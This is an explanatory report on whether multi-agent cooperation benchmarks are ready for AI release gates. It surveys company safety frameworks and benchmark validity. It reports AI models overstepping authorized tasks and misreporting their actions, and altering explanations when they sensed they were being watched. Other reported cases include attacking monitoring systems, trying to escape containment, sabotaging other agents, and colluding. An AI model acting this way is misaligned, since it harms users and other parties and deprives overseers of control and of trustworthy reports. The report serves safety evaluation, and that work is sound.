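# Readiness criteria for adding multi-agent cooperation benchmarks to AI deployment gates

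## Release gates and cooperation benchmarks

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before releasing it. Several have also committed in advance to withhold a model, or release it only with added safeguards, unless they have specified test results or other evidence. Such a rule is a deployment gate, and the model whose release depends on it is the model under test.

A cooperation benchmark is a fixed set of multi-agent situations with a scoring rule, meant to measure how well or how readily AI agents cooperate. For example, the agents might share a fishery or haggle over a used car. An agent is a model together with its harness, the software around the model in a test: prompts, memory, tools, the code that parses replies, and the order of turns. Researchers made the well-known suites to study cooperation, and a suite can work well for that without being a sound basis for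 blocking a product launch.

### A gate from threat to safeguard

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went through every step of a gate. The threat was a cyberattack on well-defended systems, whether directed by a malicious user or caused by the model exceeding its instructions. OpenAI had already set the threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this level out.

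OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI feared that those flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

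On that evidence, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. The decision brought three safeguards: OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly, added monitoring that can halt a task, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model and its *Safety overview* (2026) two days after the decision.

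### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Astra's threshold concerned a capability, which is something a model can do. A propensity is something a model tends to do when it has the choice.

Most release gates are based on capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies and found capability thresholds in nine. None of the twelve listed failures of cooperation between agents as a threat it covered. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) pointed out that surveys of AI risk had also mostly treated one system at a time.

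There are decent reasons to start with capability. People who want to misuse a model already have bad intentions, so the risk depends on whether the model can help them. Capability is also easier to prove than propensity. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits. Measuring a propensity such as honesty means finding out how often the model is honest across many situations, which someone has to choose, so a single honest act shows very little.

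Capability is a poor proxy for propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found little relationship between a model's general capability and its score. Low propensity can also be mistaken for low capability if a tester looks only at the result. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills that fails at a persuasion task because it has little tendency to manipulate. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), capability tests show which harms are possible, and propensity tests provide evidence about how likely those harms are. It also called the science of both kinds of test "nascent".

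Release decisions have since started to depend on a model's propensities. OpenAI gave Astra "honeypot" tests, in which a model facing a very hard problem could attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of one set of tests and Astra in none. Later that month the company shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had gone beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and had misreported its own actions. A cooperation benchmark would therefore not be the first propensity test to influence a launch, but it would add other agents, which make the result much harder to interpret.

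### Why the partners matter

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's points, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores higher by defecting whatever B does. Defecting earns A 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

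This is a mixed-motive situation, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players prefer 3 points each to 1 point each, but each would most like to defect while the other cooperates. It is also a social dilemma, a type of mixed-motive situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Haggling over a bicycle is mixed-motive but not a social dilemma, because the buyer and seller both want a sale and disagree about the price, but neither has a selfish move that benefits them regardless of what the other does.

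Suppose the game runs for ten rounds and the model under test plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. (Partners are the other agents in a test episode, whether copies of the model under test, other models, scripted bots or people.) In self-play, meaning episodes among copies of one model, it cooperates in all ten rounds and earns 30 points. In cross-play, meaning episodes among different models, it might meet a model that always defects. It would then cooperate only in the first round and earn 9 points to its partner's 14. Its cooperation rate would fall from 100% to 10%, although the model itself had not changed. In a single-round match against the same partner, the rate would be 100%.

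Self-play can also hide the difference between a model that always cooperates and one that plays tit for tat, since each earns 30 points with a copy of itself. Against the constant defector, the model that always cooperates earns nothing in ten rounds, while the defector collects 50.

The best strategy also depends on the expected length of the game. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never again. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, and defecting throughout is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. A model that defects in one-off games and cooperates in long ones may therefore be following one consistent policy, and a benchmark with only one kind of game will misrepresent it.

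Experiments with real models support this, though not evenly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, sold goods for an average of $18.63 to other Opus agents and $24.18 to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of that gap may come from the mix of goods, but for the same item, an Opus buyer still paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, a large difference in a market with a median price of $12. A seller's score in such a market therefore depends partly on which model is buying.

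Run length mattered in a more hostile experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated with scripts that killed rival processes and code disguised as a competitor's. Yet of 120 four-hour runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out by force, then reversed this and made peace, so a test that stopped at the lockout would have recorded conflict instead of a truce.

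The evidence on the harness is more mixed. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave agents a directory of other agents who held documents they needed. Many contacted nobody unless the task's wording named the agent with the missing document. A benchmark could easily score that as unwillingness to cooperate. By contrast, instructions made little difference in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books for their users. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, says that agents ordered to be ruthless did better there than considerate ones by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large. Evaluators can't assume in advance that a given prompt is harmless or that it explains everything, so they have to vary it and compare the results.

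### Three families of benchmark

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a benchmark in which agents learn by trial and reward in small video-game worlds and then face unfamiliar bots in test scenarios. The original suite had about 85 of these scenarios, and its makers thought that success in them would require an understanding of trust, forgiveness and deception, among other things.

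In shared-resource simulations such as GovSim (2024), several language-model agents draw on a common stock, like the fish in a lake, that recovers only if they leave enough of it. The score depends on how long the stock lasts and how much the agents take.

In negotiation arenas, agents bargain over prices or contract terms, and the scorer records whether they reached a deal and what each side got. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, has described a competition at MIT that matched entrants' agents in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations.

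### What a usable test needs

To be used in a release gate, any of these benchmarks should be reliable, robust to prompt changes and reproducible, and the driving test again illustrates all three. A benchmark is reliable if repeated runs on the same model give the same verdict, just as a learner who drives equally well on two mornings should get the same result both times. It has prompt robustness if the score stays the same when the wording or format changes but the rules and payoffs do not. Similarly, a learner's mark shouldn't depend on whether the examiner says "take the next left" or "turn left at the junction". A benchmark is reproducible if another team can obtain the same result from the published materials, as a second test centre should with the same learner.

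A test can have all of these qualities and still be worthless if it lacks construct validity, which means that it measures the quality it is named after and not something else. For example, a learner may fail because she barely speaks the examiner's language. Similarly, a model may score badly on a cooperation benchmark because it got the arithmetic wrong and overfished the lake, or because it formatted its reply badly.

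Threat-model validity is harder to achieve. A benchmark has it when a bad score predicts the specific harm the gate exists to prevent and a good score predicts its absence. A driving test, for example, may measure steering and parking well but not predict who will drive drunk. At a release gate, a test without this validity can produce false passes, which clear harmful models, and false alarms, which fail harmless ones. Almost everyone also drives carefully with an examiner in the car. Similarly, a model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour.

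According to Realtid, Project Swap noted that human brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams, and suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a check that the agent has understood its client.

### Agents that act for different people

This matters because agents don't always work in teams under one owner. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, uses the word "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. If all the agents in a session have the same principal, that principal can settle any dispute, but when agents with different principals disagree, nobody has authority over all of them.

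Such encounters already happen in business. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Other products act for consumers. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and a Google service that calls small businesses to ask about prices. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site.

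Consumers are much more cautious than the companies. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* reports that only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, and that 12% of merchants call themselves truly ready for such sales. Anthropic nonetheless calls an increase in real-world dealings between agents "imminent", though it has a commercial interest in that increase. The supplier deals are firmer evidence because they don't depend on a forecast.

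Some evidence also suggests that testing one model at a time misses problems that appear between agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs in which commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked for separate principals. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The scenarios were artificial, so the runs cannot show how often people are harmed in practice.

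## Decide what role the test will play in the release decision

A cooperation benchmark can be useful long before it is good enough to block a launch. How good it needs to be depends on what the company will do with the score, so whoever runs the release gate should decide the test's role first. They should do this before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it is tempting to give the test more weight if the result is welcome and less if it isn't.

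### Four possible roles

The least demanding role for the test is as a research measure, which informs only the people who build and study models. A team might run GovSim on each new version of a model to see whether its agents still catch all the fish in the simulated lake. The test then needs little more than clear rules and a scoring method that other researchers can follow. If the score is wrong, the team loses a few weeks investigating an effect that doesn't exist.

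OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "Research Categories" for capabilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The research categories at that time included long-range autonomy and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, but none concerned how agents treat one another. Failures of cooperation would also have difficulty qualifying for tracking, because researchers have no agreed way to measure them, and many of those seen so far, such as an agent overpaying for second-hand goods, are neither severe nor irreversible.

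The test's next possible role is to supply a result for the system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model. People outside the company may act on a score published there. For example, a retailer might choose a purchasing agent because its model cooperated in 94% of episodes. The evaluators therefore have to show that the test measures cooperation rather than arithmetic, and that the score doesn't depend on one lucky wording of the prompt. An error here misleads buyers or gives a model an undeserved reputation.

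Even an accurate figure can reassure people too much. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks of computer use, 3.4% of GPT-6 Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in tests of its ability to evade oversight, Astra began to recognise when it was being watched and altered its explanations to suit the study. The lower figure may well reflect better behaviour, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know about this reason for caution.

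In the third role, a bad score triggers a closer investigation. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that Anthropic adopted this arrangement for its threshold on a model's ability to replicate and adapt without human help. Until October 2024, a model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic then decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that, when reached, would lead to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards.

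If the test is used to trigger investigations, repeated runs must give the same verdict. The evaluators must also have named the harm they fear, or the investigators won't know what to look for. A false alarm wastes some expert time, but a false pass is worse because nobody looks any further. The company can reduce that danger by investigating after every bad score and never using a good score to cancel an investigation that staff would otherwise have carried out. If staff begin to skip investigations whenever the score is good, the test is in effect clearing models for release.

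In the last role, passing the test is a condition of release. The test must then meet every requirement, including the two hardest, which are that another team can reproduce the result and that the score predicts what the model does in use. A false pass lets a harmful model reach the public with apparent approval. A false alarm delays a harmless product or adds safeguards, which can be expensive. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, adds roughly 20% to the computing bill.

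Making the test a condition of release also gives the developer a reason to train for the score. The easiest way to raise a cooperation score may be to make the model cooperate with everybody, which lets any partner that always defects exploit it.

### Anthropic: from required tests to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was close to an automatic rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

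In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Both reasons apply fairly strongly to cooperation benchmarks, and most published results on these benchmarks come from models that companies have already replaced.

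Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains no list of tests that a model must pass, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones. The report has to cover:

- the threats that Anthropic considered
- the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour
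- the safeguards in place
- the reasons for believing that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their argument depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. A release between reports needs its own published analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

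Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic has not matched them. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances.

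Anthropic's policy doesn't name any multi-agent test. If Anthropic wanted to use one, it would fit most naturally under the threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where the company already promises to report on its models' propensities. The policy also suggests that developers may need evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. A cooperation score could contribute to that evidence if someone could explain how it relates to those propensities.

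Anthropic's difficulty in defining a threshold for automated AI research suggests that "uncooperative" will be hard to define in a sentence. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the threshold in April and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

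### OpenAI and Google DeepMind: thresholds with a review on top

OpenAI has kept more explicit thresholds. Its 2025 framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews the evidence and can recommend release or ask for stronger protections or further evaluation before company leaders decide. A worrying result on a cooperation benchmark could therefore trigger more testing without any change to the framework.

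However, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reports that the company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's later publications give an idea of the direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

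OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI still uses the High and Critical levels. It applied them to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the system card at length.

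If a cooperation benchmark were used in a safety case, someone would have to write out the argument connecting its score to the harm, and a reviewer could then challenge each step. Reporting the score in a table of results requires no such explanation.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability. It defines "critical capability levels", and when a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before release. Neither the framework nor the other policies in METR's comparison list cooperation failures between agents as a threat.

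### The EU Code names collusion but sets no test

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says these providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

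Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and must examine a model's propensities as possible sources of risk. The law firm BCLP cites examples from the chapter's appendix, including misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and lawlessness. The appendix also lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems.

The Code therefore comes closer to the subject than any of the companies' frameworks. It requires a provider to consider whether collusion could be a source of systemic risk, but doesn't prescribe a test for collusion or a score that a model must reach. A company could satisfy this part of the Code with a reasoned analysis, without running a cooperation benchmark.

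Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they should consider the system architecture and other software into which a model may be integrated, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. An agent's treatment of other agents depends partly on its harness, so a provider that tested only the bare model would have trouble defending the result under this principle.

The Code has not led OpenAI to adopt a threshold for collusion. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. The company kept the Preparedness Framework, with its three tracked areas, as the foundation.

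### Tests of agents together in system cards

The closest thing to a multi-agent test in a 2026 system card is the section "Unintended Agent-to-agent Communication" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It covers proactive searches and unintended engagement with messages from external agents. OpenAI placed the section among its alignment tests, apart from the preparedness assessment. None of the framework's thresholds depends on it, so of the four roles, it fits that of a reported result.

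OpenAI runs a related exercise on its own research systems. It says teams of its strongest models try to escape their restrictions, including by trying to contact agents from which they are supposed to be isolated. This tests whether the containment holds, but it reveals less about what the models would do unprompted. The concern stems from the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI has said that more than 1,000 of its agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

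Both of OpenAI's checks test for agents that work together when they shouldn't, while Melting Pot, GovSim and the negotiation arenas mostly reward cooperation. A model that is very willing to coordinate might do well on those suites and badly on OpenAI's checks, so a gate that required only a high cooperation score could favor models that also coordinate when they shouldn't.

None of the four frameworks makes a test of cooperation, conflict or collusion a condition of release, and no 2026 system card appears to either. A company that introduced such a condition would have no precedent to follow.

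### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

The closest precedent is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back for overstepping its tasks and misreporting its actions. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

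GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

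GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before the task is finished. Jain said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Persistence helps an agent finish tasks but can also lead it to overstep its scope, so a developer who trains hard against either stopping early or overstepping may bring back the other. Cooperation has a similar problem, because an agent that gives way easily will reach many deals but on worse terms for its user.

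The press accounts leave out most of what an outside evaluator would want to know, including the names of the two evaluations, the scores, the number of runs, the pass threshold and whether any of the tests involved other agents.

Some accounts also mix in results from GPT-6 Astra, a different model that OpenAI had already released. Eastern Eye reports that in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. The results are worrying, but they do not explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1.

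The next release makes OpenAI's rule even harder to work out. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI released it anyway, so a decline in honest reporting is apparently not enough on its own to stop a launch. Perhaps GPT-6.1's reporting declined further, or perhaps OpenAI's decision depended on the model also overstepping its scope.

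From the outside, senior staff seem to have shelved GPT-6.1 on their own judgement after seeing worrying propensity results, rather than by applying a fixed rule. Relying on judgement lets staff weigh evidence that nobody anticipated and act on a test before it is perfect. But nobody outside the company can check whether the tests were good enough to justify their influence, or whether the same results would stop the next model when a competitor is about to launch. Jackson (2026) goes further in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, arguing that the decision was probably right but that a private company should not be the one to make it.

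A cooperation benchmark could gain influence informally if someone raises a bad score in a launch meeting. A company can guard against this by writing down beforehand what role the test will play and what will happen after a bad score. Until someone has shown that the benchmark predicts how systems behave in use, a bad score can justify closer investigation at most.

### Requirements for each role

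The table lists six requirements for judging a cooperation benchmark. The last column gives the lowest role to which each requirement applies, and the requirement also applies to every higher role. How many errors a gate can tolerate is a separate question that depends on the pass rule.

| Requirement | What the evaluators have to show | Needed from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Who could be hurt, by what behaviour, and in what kind of product | Trigger for closer investigation |
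| Construct shown | Low scores come from how the model treats its partners, and not from bad arithmetic or formatting | Result in a system card |
| Wording varied | The score stays the same when the prompt changes but the rules and payoffs do not | Result in a system card |
| Verdict repeatable | Repeated runs on the same model lead to the same verdict | Trigger for closer investigation |
| Result reproduced | Another team obtains the same result from the published materials | Condition of release |
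| Conduct predicted | A bad score predicts the named harm in use, and a good score predicts its absence | Condition of release |

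## Name the harm the test is meant to predict

A release gate rests on a claim about what will happen if the company releases the model. The evaluators should write this claim down before they choose a benchmark. It should name the model, the use, the partners, the harm and its rate, and the behaviour in the test that indicates the harm. For a model that will bargain on behalf of retailers, the claim might be:

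> If retailers use this model to negotiate with suppliers' agents, it will threaten a supplier without its user's permission in more than one negotiation in 1,000. Unauthorised threats in simulated negotiations indicate this.

A prediction of a specific harm is more useful than "the model is uncooperative", because evidence could prove it wrong. It also requires evaluators to identify the victim. An agent that overpays harms its user, one that makes threats harms its partner, and one that helps fix prices harms customers outside the negotiation.

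The company can use the rate to estimate how much harm to expect. At a rate of one unauthorised threat per 1,000 negotiations, a retailer that holds 50,000 negotiations a year would see about 50. The company can also use the rate to check whether a test is too small, since 100 test episodes would have a 90% chance of missing a harm that rare. The indicator has to be concrete enough for two people to read the same transcript and agree on whether the harm occurred. For example, "I'll buy elsewhere" is ordinary bargaining, but "cut your price or I'll report you to the regulator" is a threat.

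*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to connect named harms to tests by using GPT-5.1 to match 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, to six simple two-player games. Only 604 of the risks involved a strategic interaction, and those matched three games each on average. A label such as "arms race" is therefore too vague to define a test. Depending on what each side expects to gain, the same risk might be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to.

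The choice of game can change the verdict. Across 1,535 scenarios, 15 models from 2024 and 2025 failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together in 39% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both chose that action 63% of the time overall, but Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 85% of stag hunts and only 18% of prisoner's dilemmas, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 31% and 59%. These figures depend heavily on GPT-5.1, which wrote the scenarios and judged whether they were realistic. Two people checked the game type of 30 of them.

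### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides multi-agent failures into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. The report's example is an experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed its own convention correctly, so both would probably have passed a self-play test.

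Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone else. This definition covers wars and lawsuits, as well as overfished lakes and sales that fall through although both sides wanted them. In one military simulation, language models controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even when the scenario started out neutral and peaceful options were available.

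Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else or that the agents' principals don't want. Many German petrol stations began to use price-setting algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, their margins rose by 28% after both adopted the algorithms. The algorithms were much simpler than today's language models, and they could have learned that keeping prices high was profitable without anyone programming them to collude.

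According to the report, miscoordination will probably become less common as agents get better at communicating, except where they have no time to talk. Conflict and collusion may get worse as models improve, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a selfish goal or hiding an agreement. A gate for frontier models should probably focus more on conflict and collusion.

The usual way of scoring cooperation can also reward collusion. GT-HarmBench, like many such tests, adds up the two players' payoffs. If the players were petrol stations, agreeing to overcharge drivers would be the best possible result, because the drivers' losses aren't counted.

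### Dispositions that could make conflict severe

Most conflicts end in a bad deal or no deal, but a few dispositions could make the outcome far worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, studies these dispositions because it wants to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Its main concern, as Taylor describes it in *Measurement Research Agenda*, is that advanced AI agents in conflict with one another might deliberately create suffering. The agenda proposes to identify the properties that make this more likely, design ways to detect them, and test current systems for them.

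#### Spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means the agent wants this for its own sake. An agent that undercuts a competitor to win a contract isn't spiteful in this sense, even if the competitor suffers.

Their argument starts from a trade-off that every negotiator faces. A tougher demand brings a better deal if the other side accepts, but it raises the risk of a fight that destroys resources. Macé and colleagues explain that a spiteful agent minds such a fight less because its opponent loses too, and values winning more because the opponent gets less.

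Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units. One can either propose an equal split, which the other will certainly accept, or demand 8 units, which the other will accept half the time. If the other refuses, they fight, and each ends up with 1 unit. An agent that cares only about its own share proposes the equal split, because 5 units is better than an average of 4.5.

If the agent also subtracts a fraction *s* of the other's share from its own satisfaction, the equal split is worth 5 − 5*s* and the tough demand is worth 4.5 − 1.5*s* on average. The tough demand is worth more when *s* is greater than one seventh. A fairly mild dislike of the other's success is therefore enough to produce a fight half the time, and each fight destroys 8 of the 10 units.

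Macé and colleagues note that spite does not necessarily raise the expected cost of conflict. For example, an opponent who knows that an agent is spiteful might make it a better offer. But they also warn that spite could prevent well-intentioned AIs from forming alliances to deter hostile ones.

Developers could unintentionally train models to be spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests avoiding training that selects agents for their performance relative to others, because it rewards an agent as much for hurting a competitor as for doing better itself. A company that trained its models to rank higher on a negotiation leaderboard could create this incentive. The Center also suggests filtering out human feedback that rewards spite.

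#### Excessive punishment

Some punishment is useful, because other agents are more likely to exploit one that never retaliates. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of 10 and the victim detects it half the time. A penalty slightly above 20 makes cheating a loss on average. A penalty of 200 deters a rational cheater no better, but it does about ten times the damage when imposed, including on an agent that did nothing wrong. Agents can make false accusations, as when Anthropic's coding agents mistook one another for saboteurs.

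*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a similar point about vengefulness, which it calls "a crude instrument" for sustaining cooperation. Models might acquire the trait from competitive training or from human writing. In the most extreme case, an agent might come to value punishment for its own sake. *David Althaus's Shortform* argues that fanatical people may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count almost everyone who disagrees with them as a wrongdoer. That argument is about humans, but the worry is that an AI agent with this attitude would have no reason to stop punishing its opponent once it had deterred them.

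#### Threats

An agent doesn't have to carry out a threat if the target gives in. But the threat is only credible if the agent is willing to carry it out, and the harm occurs when the target refuses. Two agents might also commit themselves to incompatible demands, with neither able to back down. The most effective threat is to do whatever the target most wants to avoid, which is one way a conflict could lead to deliberately inflicted suffering.

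Software may be unusually good at binding itself to a threat. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. An AI agent could make more complicated commitments, and over much less important matters. But commitment also helps the victims of threats, for example if an agent is known never to pay ransoms. A test should therefore distinguish between an agent that threatens others and one that firmly refuses to give in.

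Catastrophic conflict between AI agents is still speculative. It assumes powerful agents that control important resources, and nobody has seen such agents fight. A company deciding on a release this year would do better to name a smaller harm that it could observe, such as an agent sabotaging a competitor's account after losing a contract. Such sabotage would matter in itself and might also give early warning of something worse.

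### An early attempt to write test items

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) made an early attempt to test some of these dispositions in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. They collected 786 short scenarios, some written by paid workers and others by text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. About half concerned punishment, with the model choosing a harsh, proportionate or lenient response to someone who had broken an agreement or harmed another person. The rest were prisoner's dilemmas and games about sharing money or other resources.

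The punishment items address punitiveness directly, but none of the games tests threats, and none is a good test of spite. The ultimatum game comes closest to testing spite. One player offers to divide something, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing, so a spiteful player might reject a low offer to hurt the proposer. Chan and colleagues couldn't find convincing reasons for the proposer to lose out in their stories, so they let the proposer keep the money. With that change, a spiteful player gains nothing by rejecting the offer.

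Good test items were hard to write. Chan and colleagues discarded 34 of 80 human-written prisoner's dilemmas, often because the story described a different game. They also hired three contractors to check the model-written scenarios, then rechecked 20 from each game. They found faults in 30% of the accepted items for punishment and 85% of those for the prisoner's dilemma. In many of those stories, a model could have chosen sensibly and still received a meaningless score. GT-HarmBench's much cleaner scenarios suggest that newer models have made the writing easier, though it covers neither spite nor punishment as such.

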